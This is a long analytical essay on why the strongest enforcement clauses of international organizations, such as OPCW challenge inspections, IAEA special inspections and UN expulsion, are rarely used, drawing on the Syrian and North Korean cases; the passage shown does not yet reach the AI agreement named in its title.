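# Why the strongest enforcement clauses of international organizations are rarely used, and what that means for an AI agreement

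## What the strongest enforcement clauses are and how often they have been used

An enforcement clause is a treaty provision that allows an international organization or its members to investigate, penalize or exclude a member for breaking the rules. Some severe clauses have no known uses. The United Nations (UN) Charter allows members to expel a state that persistently violates the Charter's principles, but the UN has never expelled a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, allows any member to demand an international inspection of any site in another member state, but no government is known to have done so.

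*International Organizations*, an introductory textbook by Hurd, names a few organizations that can do real damage to a rule-breaker: the International Monetary Fund can withhold loans, the UN Security Council can authorize military action, and the World Trade Organization can authorize trade sanctions. The rest rely mainly on persuasion, reputation and status. But several organizations with no troops and little money have clauses that go well beyond persuasion, and their members have rarely used them.

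### The ladder of measures

In *The Enforcement Authority of International Institutions*, Röben (2008) defined enforcement as public action meant to prevent or respond to the violation of a norm. He sorted enforcement methods partly by how much they change the targeted state's legal position. This gives a rough scale, from measures that only embarrass a government to measures that take something away from it.

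Reporting is the weakest form of enforcement. Members regularly report to the organization on how they have carried out the treaty, officials or experts discuss the reports, and any pressure comes from publicity. Röben considered this probably one of the oldest methods and still the most common. Many treaties also offer members help with meeting their obligations. Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a member that expects to miss its targets can report this itself and ask for technical and financial support.

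An inquiry deals with one set of accusations against one state. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that writes and supervises labour conventions, has a well-developed inquiry procedure. At its highest level, a commission of inquiry made up of three independent members establishes the facts and recommends what the government should change.

Inspection on demand is more intrusive because inspectors enter a place that the state did not offer to show them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely visits declared sites. If it cannot otherwise verify a state's declarations, it can also ask for a special inspection, which may cover undeclared places. The equivalent for chemical weapons is the challenge inspection, which another member state requests.

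After an investigation, a political body can issue a formal finding of violation, which declares that a member has broken the rules. The finding itself damages only the member's standing, but it often makes harsher measures possible. For example, when the IAEA's Board of Governors, a body of 35 states, finds a member in non-compliance, the agency's Statute requires the Board to report the case to the Security Council.

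Suspension is the temporary loss of some or all rights of membership. In *Outcasting the Aggressor*, Buscemi (2022) catalogued the measures that organizations took against Russia after it invaded Ukraine and graded them by severity. She called the loss of a few participation rights mild, an interruption of the organization's services strict, the suspension of all rights and privileges severe, and expulsion extreme. Expulsion predates the UN, whose predecessor, the League of Nations, expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland.

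Referral to the Security Council is usually the last resort, since the Council can impose binding sanctions or authorize force. *Compliance and Enforcement* (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, 2019), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes the tools available under weapons treaties as a range from technical assistance to Security Council referral.

The strongest measures are harder to rank than the weaker ones. Expulsion ends the organization's hold over a state, even though it sounds like the harshest penalty. A referral passes the case to a stronger body and keeps the state as a member. Buscemi considered suspension more constructive than expulsion because other members can keep pressing a suspended state from within the organization.

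### The parts of a clause

Every enforcement clause has the same four parts, and clauses that look alike can differ a great deal in each of them.

The trigger is the act that sets the clause in motion, which can be a complaint, a request, a vote or sometimes a missed payment. The accuser is whoever starts the process, and in most organizations that is a government or a senior official. The ILO is unusual because any delegate to its annual Conference can file a complaint against a member state that has ratified the convention at issue. Each member state sends four delegates, two for the government and one each for employers and workers, and every delegate votes individually. A trade unionist can therefore accuse a government without any other government's support.

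The decision rule is the vote a clause needs to go ahead, which can be a simple majority, two thirds, unanimity or no vote at all. A single organization may use several rules. Under the ILO Constitution (ILO 2015), the Conference by default decides by a simple majority of the votes cast. However, a member whose unpaid contributions equal two full years' dues loses its vote automatically, and restoring it takes a two-thirds vote of the Conference. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a reverse vote, in which a measure goes ahead unless enough members vote to stop it. A challenge inspection proceeds unless three quarters of the 41-state Executive Council object within 12 hours.

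Some clauses specify the consequence for the accused, such as expulsion, while others leave it open. Article 33 of the ILO Constitution applies when a state ignores a commission of inquiry. It lets the Conference take whatever action it considers "wise and expedient" to secure compliance, which in principle could be mild or severe.

### The record of use

The table covers clauses from the organizations whose enforcement powers scholars discuss most. A date beside a count is the date of the latest reliable tally, and "none known since" means no later use was known as of late 2026.

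| Clause | Year of origin | Who can trigger it | Vote needed | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO Article 26 (commission of inquiry) | 1919 | A member that has ratified the same convention, any Conference delegate, or the Governing Body | Simple majority of the Governing Body | 15 commissions by March 2025; no new one by April 2026 |
| ILO Article 33 (measures against a state that ignores a commission) | 1919 | The Governing Body | Simple majority of the Conference | 3 (Myanmar 2000, Belarus 2023, Myanmar 2025) |
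| IAEA special inspection | 1972 (model safeguards agreement) | The IAEA's Director General, or the state itself | None for the request; a Board majority to press a state that refuses | 2 by 2019 (Romania 1992, North Korea 1993); none known since |
| Chemical Weapons Convention challenge inspection | 1993 | Any member state | Reverse vote: three quarters of the Executive Council can stop it | 0 by 2019; none known since |
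| World Health Organization (WHO) Constitution, Article 7 (suspension of votes and services) | 1946 | The World Health Assembly | Two thirds | Routine for unpaid dues; for other conduct, a few cases in the 1960s (South Africa, Portugal) |
| WHO dispute procedure (International Health Regulations, Article 56) | 2005 | Any state in a dispute with another | None, but arbitration needs both sides' consent | None known |
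| UN Charter Article 5 (suspension) | 1945 | The Security Council, against a state already under Council enforcement action | Nine of 15 Council members with no veto, then two thirds of the General Assembly | 0 |
| UN Charter Article 6 (expulsion) | 1945 | The Security Council | Same as Article 5 | 0 |
| European Union (EU) Treaty, Article 7 (suspension of rights) | 1997; warning stage added 2001 | A third of member states or the Commission; for a warning, also the European Parliament | Four fifths of the Council for a warning; unanimity of the other members for a finding | Warning stage begun twice (Poland 2017, Hungary 2018); no finding or suspension |

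The ILO total comes from the International Organisation of Employers' factsheet on the Article 26 procedure (2025), which describes the commission of inquiry as a tool for persistent and serious violations that a government has repeatedly refused to address. *ILO invokes Article 33 on Myanmar* (2025), a statement by the regional trade union federation ITUC-Asia Pacific, reports that the Conference adopted its 2025 resolution by consensus and that this was the third use of Article 33 in the ILO's history. The IAEA and chemical weapons figures are from Revill and colleagues.

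High voting thresholds cannot fully explain why these clauses are rarely used. The UN Charter's clauses are hard to use, so it is unsurprising that nobody has used them. But nobody has used the challenge inspection either, although it has one of the lowest hurdles in the table. A single government can start one, and only a large majority acting within hours can stop it. Article 33 needs only a simple majority, yet the ILO has invoked it three times in more than a century.

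In a wider survey, Buscemi also found that universal organizations, meaning those open to all states, had rarely suspended or expelled members. The notable examples dated from the 1960s and 1970s, chiefly against apartheid South Africa and colonial Portugal, and the provisions then went unused for years. Regional organizations, she noted, had increasingly suspended members over coups and gross human rights abuses. Between February 24 and June 20, 2022, 13 organizations restricted or ended Russia's participation, and most of them had never taken such a step before. The UN still did not use Article 5 or 6. The General Assembly instead suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council under a separate rule that is much easier to use.

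How often these clauses have been used depends partly on what counts as a use. Romania asked for its own special inspection, and North Korea refused the one that the IAEA requested, so Revill and colleagues concluded that nobody had really tested the tool outside a cooperative setting. A stricter count, limited to contested special inspections that took place, would be zero. The ILO total depends on whether to include the commission of inquiry on Nicaragua, which the Governing Body agreed to set up in March 2025. The Governing Body named the commission's members that June, but the work had still not started by March 2026. In its statement to the *ILO Governing Body, 356th session* (2026), the European Union regretted that unpaid contributions had forced cuts affecting the ILO's supervision of its conventions. According to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the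 period 2025–26* (2026), the Governing Body then settled how to fund the commission's estimated cost of $810,244 and decided that it should begin without delay.

### The missing denominator

Counts like these are weak evidence on their own that enforcement clauses do not work, though they are often taken as proof. Interpreting them requires knowing how often each clause could have been used, and for most of these organizations nobody has a good figure for that. Two uses in 30 years would be a strong record if there had been three serious violations in that time, but a poor one if there had been 60.

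The ILO comes closest to having a known rate of use, because complaints are documented. According to the employers' federation, delegates and governments had filed complaints against 50 of the ILO's 187 members as of March 2025. Of those, 38 had faced one complaint and 12 had faced two or more. That makes at least 62 complaints and 15 commissions of inquiry, or at most about one commission for every four complaints.

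The complaints that never reached a commission had varied outcomes. In its 2025–26 session year the ILO's Governing Body put off decisions on Bangladesh, where it noted progress on labour law reform, and on Guatemala. It closed a case against Chile, reasoning that the regular supervisory system had handled two earlier complaints of the same kind. A complaint against Saudi Arabia ended in November 2026, after the government reached an agreement with workers' representatives. Amnesty International's *Closure of ILO Complaint a Blow for Migrant Workers* (2026) called the closure premature. Whether the Saudi case was a success for the clause or a retreat from it depends on what happens to the workers, but a count of commissions omits the case either way.

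The number of complaints is also a poor measure of violations, because it includes only the cases that somebody chose to bring. Hurd described a version of this problem at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. Most governments that lose there change their policies as the Court requires, although it has almost no power to make them. This may be because disputes reach a judgment only when both sides are comfortable having the Court resolve them, in which case the high compliance rate would result from which disputes get that far. Complaints under enforcement clauses are selected in a similar way, and the cases that nobody brings may well be the hardest ones.

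Revill and colleagues judged that outright violations of weapons treaties are rare, and if so, few inspections would be expected. But sarin and chlorine were used on the battlefield in the Syrian civil war, a grave and very public case, and no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection. The rarity of violations therefore does not fully explain the zero in the table. In the nuclear case, Iran has not let the IAEA into the sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. The Reuters correspondent Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were still pressing for access at the agency's board on November 19, 2026.

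Even with perfect records of known violations, the rate at which a clause is used would be hard to interpret for two more reasons. Inspections are one way violations are discovered, so leaving an inspection clause unused may reduce the number of known violations against which its use is measured. A clause can also influence behavior simply because it could be used (its shadow effect), so a clause that deters every violation and one that everyone ignores would both show zero uses. The most informative evidence therefore comes from cases where a violation was public and governments had to decide openly whether to act.

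Five explanations for the disuse recur in the writing on these clauses, and they are not all compatible:

- The accuser bears the cost of an accusation, including retaliation and damaged relations, while all members share the benefit, so each government waits for another to go first.
- Officials and governments hold back because a refused or botched attempt could discredit the clause, or the organization itself.
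- The states that wrote the clauses made them hard to use on purpose, since each of them could imagine being the accused.
- The clauses work without being used, because governments make concessions in order to avoid them.
- Most violations come from a lack of money, staff or administrative capacity, and penalties do nothing to cure that.

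## First view: the accuser pays and everyone benefits (chemical weapons inspections)

The first explanation is that the accuser alone bears the harm from an accusation that benefits every member. Besides facing retaliation and damaged relations, the accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, may be accused in return, and will look reckless if investigators find nothing. The political scientist Alexander Thompson called the general problem the "sanctioners' dilemma" in *The Rational Enforcement of International Law* (2009). States that all want a rule-breaker punished may each prefer that another state do it.

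### A worked example

Suppose that a violation harms each of 20 states by 1 unit. Any of them can trigger an enforcement clause, which has a 0.3 chance of ending the violation, but the accuser loses 0.5 units by doing so. Its expected gain is only 0.3 units, so any state that accuses can expect to end up 0.2 units worse off than if nobody had acted. Yet the expected benefit to the whole group is 6 units (20 × 0.3), twelve times what the accuser loses.

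The result changes for a state that loses more than about 1.7 units from the violation (0.5 ÷ 0.3), because it gains by accusing alone. The theory therefore predicts that accusers will mostly be victims, neighbors or rivals of the violator. The result also changes if two states accuse jointly and split the 0.5, since each then gives up 0.25 for an expected gain of 0.3.

Reducing the accuser's loss helps less than one might expect. If the loss falls to 0.2, any state would gain 0.1 by accusing, but 0.3 if another state accused instead. Suppose that all 20 states accuse with the same probability, and that a second accusation adds nothing to the first. The probability settles where accusing and waiting are equally attractive, which requires a one-in-three chance that at least one of the other 19 states accuses (0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1). Each state then accuses about 2 percent of the time, and there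 is a 65 percent chance that nobody does. With only two states, that chance would be 44 percent.

The accuser also has little to collect if it wins. Andrew Guzman, a legal scholar, made a related point in *The Cost of Credibility* (2002), a paper on why governments leave binding dispute procedures out of so many treaties. A domestic court can move money from the loser to the winner, but a state that loses an international case mostly loses reputation, which does not pass to the winner.

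Exposing intelligence is probably one of the biggest drawbacks of accusing another state of violating a weapons treaty. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argued in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that governments often want to reveal what they know about another state's violations but fear giving away their sources and methods. They found that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA once the agency became better at protecting it. The risk to the accuser therefore depends partly on who sees the evidence.

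### How a challenge inspection works

The challenge inspection is the best test of this view because, unlike in most other organizations, the accuser does not need to win a vote. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, sets out the procedure. The accuser sends a request, which can cover undeclared sites, to the Executive Council and the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body in The Hague that carries out the convention.

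An inspection request must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an airport), the size and type of site, and the provisions that the state may have broken. It must also include "all appropriate information" behind the concern, but the convention sets no standard of proof. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop where 28 experts from eight countries worked through an imaginary inspection. They concluded that the evidence in a request could be far from conclusive and that the request need not reveal its sources.

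The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only on the grounds that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. Stopping the inspection requires three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. Tucker noted that many of the Council's diplomats worked in Brussels and might not reach The Hague, or get instructions from home, in time.

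The convention's annex on verification, published as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets the rest of the timetable:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the inspectors arrive, at the latest | The Director-General tells the accused state which site they will visit |
| 12 hours after arrival at the point of entry | The accused state must start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
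| 24 hours after arrival | Talks at the point of entry about the site's perimeter end |
| 36 hours after arrival | The accused state must have taken the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The accused state must have given them access to the site |

The accused state can propose a different perimeter, but it must contain the whole area the accuser asked for. Tucker's experts thought a state might enlarge the area to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings at first or to give itself more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the accused state's perimeter stands. Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours, unless the accused state agrees to more.

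Managed access limits what inspectors see. The accused state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether particular listed substances are present. It may also limit the inspectors to a sample of buildings that they choose or, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to parts of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. British officials who ran trial inspections at their own government's facilities concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

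However, inspectors are allowed to check lorries leaving the site but not people or private cars, so Tucker's experts thought staff could drive out with incriminating documents. They also thought inspectors were unlikely to find anything as clear as filled munitions, though a pattern of anomalies might suggest a violation.

After the inspectors report, the Council considers whether the accused state broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If there was abuse, the Council must examine whether the accuser should bear some of the cost.

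### Accusations without requests

Members have accused each other of violations without requesting an inspection. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran, which denied the accusations. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a student law note by Greengarden, reports that the United States claimed in 2000 that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand metric tons of agent. Cuba accused the United States of violations at its base at Guantánamo Bay. In January 2002 John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, publicly defended challenge inspections as indispensable, but the United States did not go on to request one.

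Tucker expected any government considering a request to weigh politics, the protection of its intelligence sources, and the risk that the accused would demand an inspection in return. The Council is supposed to be a secure setting, but its members generally pass what they hear to their capitals, so the experts expected intelligence shared there to leak. The accuser can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by sending an observer who gives the inspectors further details in confidence.

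The convention also encourages members to consult before they request an inspection, and many governments would take a request without prior consultation as an insult. But consulting tells a guilty state that it is under suspicion and gives it time to remove evidence. Greengarden reported that China, Iran and Russia have treated consultation as compulsory, while the European Union reads the text as making it optional.

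The Iranian case helps show which risks deter governments from requesting inspections. The United States had broken off diplomatic relations with Iran in 1980, so it had little friendship or trade to lose, and it accused Iran publicly. Requesting an inspection would have added the risks of exposing American evidence, having inspectors contradict it, and prompting Iran to request an inspection of American sites. On this reading, governments are willing to make accusations but unwilling to have them tested.

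Syria is a harder case for the theory, since much of the evidence was public. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of Western air strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019) describes a special rule that the Council adopted for Syria that September. OPCW staff had to inspect any site that a member identified as part of Syria's weapons program, unless the Director-General considered the inspection unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection. No member used this rule either, although reports of new attacks began in 2014.

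In April 2018 a chlorine attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites that they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. They aimed 76 of them at a research center in Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had found nothing suspicious on two visits in 2017. Greengarden argued that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah instead. Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit, and the inspectors had not seen every area. He also counted at least 12 Council members that had condemned Syria and supported the strikes, one more than the 11 needed to prevent the Council from blocking a request.

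Britain held back in another case that year. After the March 2018 attack in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, it opened a criminal investigation, asked the OPCW to confirm the substance and blamed Russia. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian weapons program, but according to Trapp they never formally pursued it at the OPCW as a case of non-compliance. In the worked example's terms, a country attacked on its own soil should be well above the threshold at which accusing is worthwhile.

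Trapp worked at the OPCW for 13 years and had advised the convention's negotiators. He explained the Syrian case by saying that members seemed to fear "excessive political risks" and that a failed investigation could have damaged the mechanism itself. The fear of political risks fits the view that accusing harms the accuser. But a government could worry about damaging the mechanism even if accusing carried no risk to itself.

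### The substitutes

The OPCW responded to the Syrian attacks with new bodies that could work without a government requesting an inspection. In 2014 the Director-General, after informal talks with key members, set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether chemical attacks had occurred. A second team examined whether Syria had declared its whole program. Both relied on the Director-General's general authority and Syria's consent, and the Council endorsed them afterward.

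Replacing the accuser in this way had drawbacks. Members had not negotiated terms of reference for either team, so the work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would accept. This also made it easier for critics to attack the work as biased or improvised. Security risks and a hostile crowd kept the mission out of Douma for almost a week after it arrived in Syria. It eventually concluded that attackers had used a toxic chemical containing reactive chlorine.

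The mission had no mandate to name the attackers. In 2015 the UN Security Council created a joint UN–OPCW body to do that. After it began to blame Syrian forces, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate, and it closed in 2017. Britain then called for a replacement within the OPCW, where no state has a veto. In June 2018, after an intensive diplomatic campaign, 82 members voted to have the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, which led to the creation of the Investigation and Identification Team. Governments again had to push publicly, but 82 of them shared the exposure that a single accuser would have faced alone.

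### Syria's suspension and return

The new team made it possible to penalize Syria without a challenge inspection. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, by Abdulghany, the head of a Syrian human rights group, traces the steps. In April 2020 the team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Al-Lataminah in March 2017. That July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, disclose whatever else it still held and correct its original declaration. Syria did none of this.

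In April 2021 the Conference, in which all members sit, suspended Syria's right to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold office in the organization. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) noted that no member had faced such a sanction before. Syria remained a member, kept all its obligations and could still attend meetings. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) called the measure largely symbolic, though it sent a political signal. The suspension came just over four years after the attacks. Under the convention's timetable, a challenge inspection would have put inspectors inside a suspected site within five days of their arrival, if Syria had let them in.

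The suspension did not make Bashar al-Assad's government comply. The OPCW Council decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) referred to more than 11 years of obstruction by the former regime. Cooperation began after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government accepted all of the OPCW's mandates and opened sites and records. In May 2026 the organization announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets.

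The Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on July 9, 2026, when it adopted a Qatari draft decision. The draft had 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar* (2026), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The restoration did not follow the original terms. In 2021 the Conference had ruled that the suspension would last until the Director-General reported that Syria had completed every required measure. By late June 2026, according to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised were still open. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference had let the Council restore the rights in light of "any progress made" and declared that the decision set no precedent. Syria still has to resolve the open issues, and inspections continue.

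### Why a rule that favors the accuser has not produced one

The three-quarters rule removes the accuser's risk of losing a vote, but the accuser still risks leaked intelligence, retaliation and an inspection that finds nothing. The absence of requests is therefore compatible with the view that the risks to the accuser deter members from requesting inspections. The alternatives members chose support this view, since they acted against Syria when officials made the finding and a large group cast the votes.

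The rule may even expose the accuser to worse retaliation, because a reverse vote protects any request, including one made out of spite. Greengarden expected the Council to throw out a retaliatory Syrian request as frivolous. But that would take the same 31 votes as stopping any other request, so Syria would have needed only 11 members to vote against blocking it, abstain or stay away. With the Council as divided over Syria as it was in 2018, that was a real possibility.

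The Douma case is the strongest evidence that the burden on the accuser is not the whole explanation. Greengarden proposed that several states make a joint request so that no one state would bear the blame, and in the worked example two states are enough to make accusing worthwhile. The United States, Britain and France did not request an inspection, even though they were already acting together, had openly accused Syria and were prepared to bomb it. That was surely a heavier burden than signing a request.

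Their estimate of what an inspection could achieve may explain this better. If Syria was likely to refuse entry or move the evidence, the 0.3 in the example falls toward zero, and splitting the cost no longer helps. An inspection that found nothing at Barzah would also have weakened the case for the strikes. A further report might have changed few minds anyway, since the three governments said they already knew who was responsible, and Russia and Iran had rejected the findings of earlier investigations. The evidence for these motives is indirect because it comes mainly from former officials and outside experts.

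Requesting the first challenge inspection has probably also become harder over time. Tucker's experts thought that one or two a year would be healthy for the convention, and they discussed whether a member should request one simply to make the procedure normal. They expected many members to object to lowering the bar. A government that tried it would again bear the political burden, while later accusers benefited from the precedent. Two decades later, Bertha (2021) similarly argued in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the longer the procedure goes unused, the more political and media attention the first request will attract, and the more people will expect it to prove.

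## Second view: using the clause can damage the institution (IAEA special inspections)

Trapp's remark that a failed investigation could have damaged the chemical weapons mechanism suggests the second explanation, that using a strong clause can harm the organization itself. If a state refuses a formal demand without consequences, other members learn that refusing is safe. The state may also leave the treaty, ending routine inspections there. Officials who fear these outcomes may prefer to keep the clause in reserve.

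The IAEA's special inspections are a good test because the Director General can request one without a government's complaint or a vote. The Director General has no trade or alliance to lose by accusing a state, so the burden on the accuser explains less here than it did for chemical weapons. Yet in more than 30 years the agency has requested only one special inspection that the state did not want.

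### The argument for restraint

Simpson (2008), in *IAEA special inspections after Israel's raid on Syria*, argued that having a request for a special inspection rejected would hurt the agency's credibility more than never making one. Until a country refuses, a government with something to hide has to guess what would happen if it did. Simpson thought that an inspection that found nothing could also damage the agency, and that some members would resent inspections based on other countries' allegations.

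A suspect state might arrange for the inspectors to find nothing. David Kay, who had led an IAEA team in Iraq, said in the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* in early 1992 that if he were in North Korea's place, he would feed the agency false information and let it search an innocent site. He doubted that inspectors could return to a country a fourth time after three searches that found nothing.

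The agency also depends on its members for money. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the IAEA's General Conference voted to suspend technical assistance to Israel. A year later it narrowly rejected Israel's credentials, and the United States, Britain and several other delegations walked out. The United States suspended its participation for five months and froze its funding. Hans Blix, then Director General, reportedly warned that a longer absence could "cripple our operations". Simpson believed that the memory of this episode made the agency more cautious about Syria 25 years later. Those votes were the members' own decisions, but the episode shows that an accused state's friends can hurt the agency as much as the state itself can.

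### What the agency can demand

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliges members without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Paragraph 73 of the standard agreement allows the agency to make a special inspection to check a special report, which a state must file when it may have lost nuclear material. The agency may also make one when it "considers" that the information it has from the state and from routine inspections is not adequate for its task. The agency makes this judgment itself and does not have to allege a violation.

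Paragraph 77 is more cautious. The agency and the state must consult at once, and the agency gains access to additional places with the state's agreement. If they disagree, the state can take the dispute to the Board of Governors, and arbitration may follow. If the Board decides that action by the state is "essential and urgent", the state must act without waiting for the dispute to end. If the agency still cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the Board may report the case to the Security Council.

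For two decades the agency used special inspections only to recheck amounts of fuel at declared sites. It made about half a dozen of these, which the usual count of two special inspections leaves out. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been secretly enriching uranium at the same compound they had visited twice a year. That December Blix proposed special inspections that could go anywhere in a country, guided by intelligence from member states. Several developing countries on the Board protested that industrialized states might use them to hold back civilian nuclear programs.

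In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections but added that they should be rare. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, which runs its inspections, argued in the Belfer Center's *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria* (2010) that people had misread this. In his view, special inspections should be rare because most states comply, but the agency should make one whenever the need arises.

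### Romania and North Korea

In May 1992 Romania's new government asked the agency to verify unreported experiments in separating plutonium, a bomb material, under the ousted dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. The Director General reported the results that September, and the affair attracted little attention. A new government gains from exposing its predecessor, so the case is weak evidence of how an unwilling state would respond.

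North Korea had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept full inspections until 1992. It declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples suggested it had done so several times. American satellite photographs pointed to two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that seemed to hold waste from the separation. The agency's request to inspect them led to a crisis within weeks.

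| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 9, 1993 | Blix requests a special inspection of the two places; North Korea refuses |
| February 25 | The Board backs the request and gives North Korea a month to comply |
| March 12 | North Korea gives three months' notice that it will leave the NPT |
| April 1 | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and refers the case to the Security Council |
| May 11 | The Council asks North Korea to reconsider, without imposing sanctions |
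| June 11 | After talks with the United States, North Korea suspends its withdrawal a day before it takes effect |
| June 13, 1994 | North Korea leaves the IAEA but stays in the NPT |
| October 21, 1994 | The United States and North Korea agree to freeze the North's plutonium program in return for fuel and new reactors, and put off the disputed inspection |
| January 10, 2003 | North Korea announces that it is leaving the NPT |

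The sequence of events supports the fear that using the clause can drive a state to leave. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal 31 days after the agency's request and 15 days after the Board backed it. It cited the demand as one reason and a joint American and South Korean military exercise as another. The agency never inspected the two sites on the terms it had asked for. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006.

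But the request cannot have caused the violation, because North Korea had already made the false declaration that led to the request. There is also no evidence that North Korea had firmly decided to leave in 1993. It stopped its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, after winning direct talks with Washington. The notice looks more like a bargaining move, and the final departure came almost a decade later, in a new dispute over uranium enrichment. Most likely, the request brought on the crisis and gave North Korea an occasion to threaten to leave, but the weapons program had begun earlier for other reasons. There is no public record of the leadership's deliberations that could settle the question.

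The request also worked as an alarm. *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials* (Roberts 2012) examines the four most prominent recent cases of illicit nuclear activity and credits the agency with detecting only North Korea's. Blix's successor, Mohamed ElBaradei, wrote in UNIDIR's *Disarmament Forum* (1999) that a state's reluctance to cooperate gives "timely warning of possible non-compliance" and allows others to respond. On that view, even a refused inspection partly succeeds. Whether it helps or hurts the agency then depends mostly on what the Security Council does next, and in 1993 the Council did little.

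### Syria: the inspection nobody requested

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. American intelligence later identified it as an unfinished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria cleared the site, denied the claim and let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. They found uranium particles that did not match any material Syria had declared. Syria then refused further access to the site and to three other places that the agency suspected were connected to it.

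In *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (2009), the nonproliferation specialists Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, one of them a former head of the agency's safeguards department, called Syria a textbook case for the clause. The agency had been asking for access as a favor, so Syria could refuse without breaking any rule. A special inspection would make access an obligation, and a refusal would justify a finding of non-compliance. The Board could then limit the escalation by reporting Syria to the Security Council for information only. They warned that if the agency held back even here, future suspects could cite the precedent, and the power might become unusable.

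Invented numbers can illustrate their point about obligation. Suppose inspectors think there is a 40 percent chance that a state is hiding something, and a guilty state refuses access nine times in ten. If the request is voluntary, an innocent state might also refuse six times in ten, to protect secrets or out of pride, so a refusal raises the estimate only to 50 percent (0.36 out of 0.72). If refusing breaks the law, an innocent state might refuse only two times in ten, so a refusal raises the estimate to 75 percent (0.36 out of 0.48). The Board therefore learns more from a refused special inspection than from a refused voluntary request.

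Others agreed. Gregory Schulte, a former US ambassador to the agency, recommended in 2010 that diplomacy with Syria be backed by the prospect of special inspections. The US envoy at the time said that a "number of countries" were asking whether it was time for a special inspection, and Heinonen called for one that November.

The agency had several reasons for not requesting a special inspection. At first it had little evidence. When Simpson was writing, five months after the raid, the public evidence consisted mainly of press reports and disputed photographs, and American officials did not publicly present their intelligence until April 2008. She thought the Board might have rejected a request made on that basis. This reason became much weaker once inspectors had found the uranium.

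ElBaradei was also wary of treating suspicion as guilt. When the United States tried to stop technical aid to Syria in November 2008, he objected that "people and countries are innocent until proven guilty". Acton and colleagues replied that this principle fails when the accused controls access to the evidence, because a state can avoid being found guilty indefinitely by keeping inspectors out.

Politics on the Board also discouraged special inspections. Schulte wrote that Iran used the Vienna group of the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, to intimidate delegations that wanted to criticize its nuclear program. Some ambassadors told him that standing up to Iran was not worth the trouble. By 2010, diplomats expected Syria to refuse a special inspection and the agency to avoid a second confrontation while its dispute with Iran was getting worse.

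### The attempt to make inspections ordinary

On November 1, 2010, Herman Nackaerts, Heinonen's successor as head of safeguards, said publicly that the agency should use special inspections more often. According to the Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more ‘special inspections’* (2010), he called them "a normal tool" and wanted to "lower the threshold". He said they had become very hard to use because the agency had saved them for the gravest cases. He wanted to be able to consider one before a major case of non-compliance arose.

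His proposal addressed the cause of the embarrassment. If special inspections were common, a request would no longer amount to an accusation, and a single refusal would matter less. Tucker's experts had similarly hoped to make challenge inspections ordinary. But his proposal had no visible effect, and the agency has not requested a special inspection since. Roberts found in 2012 that members were still uncomfortable with inspectors entering a state without its permission.

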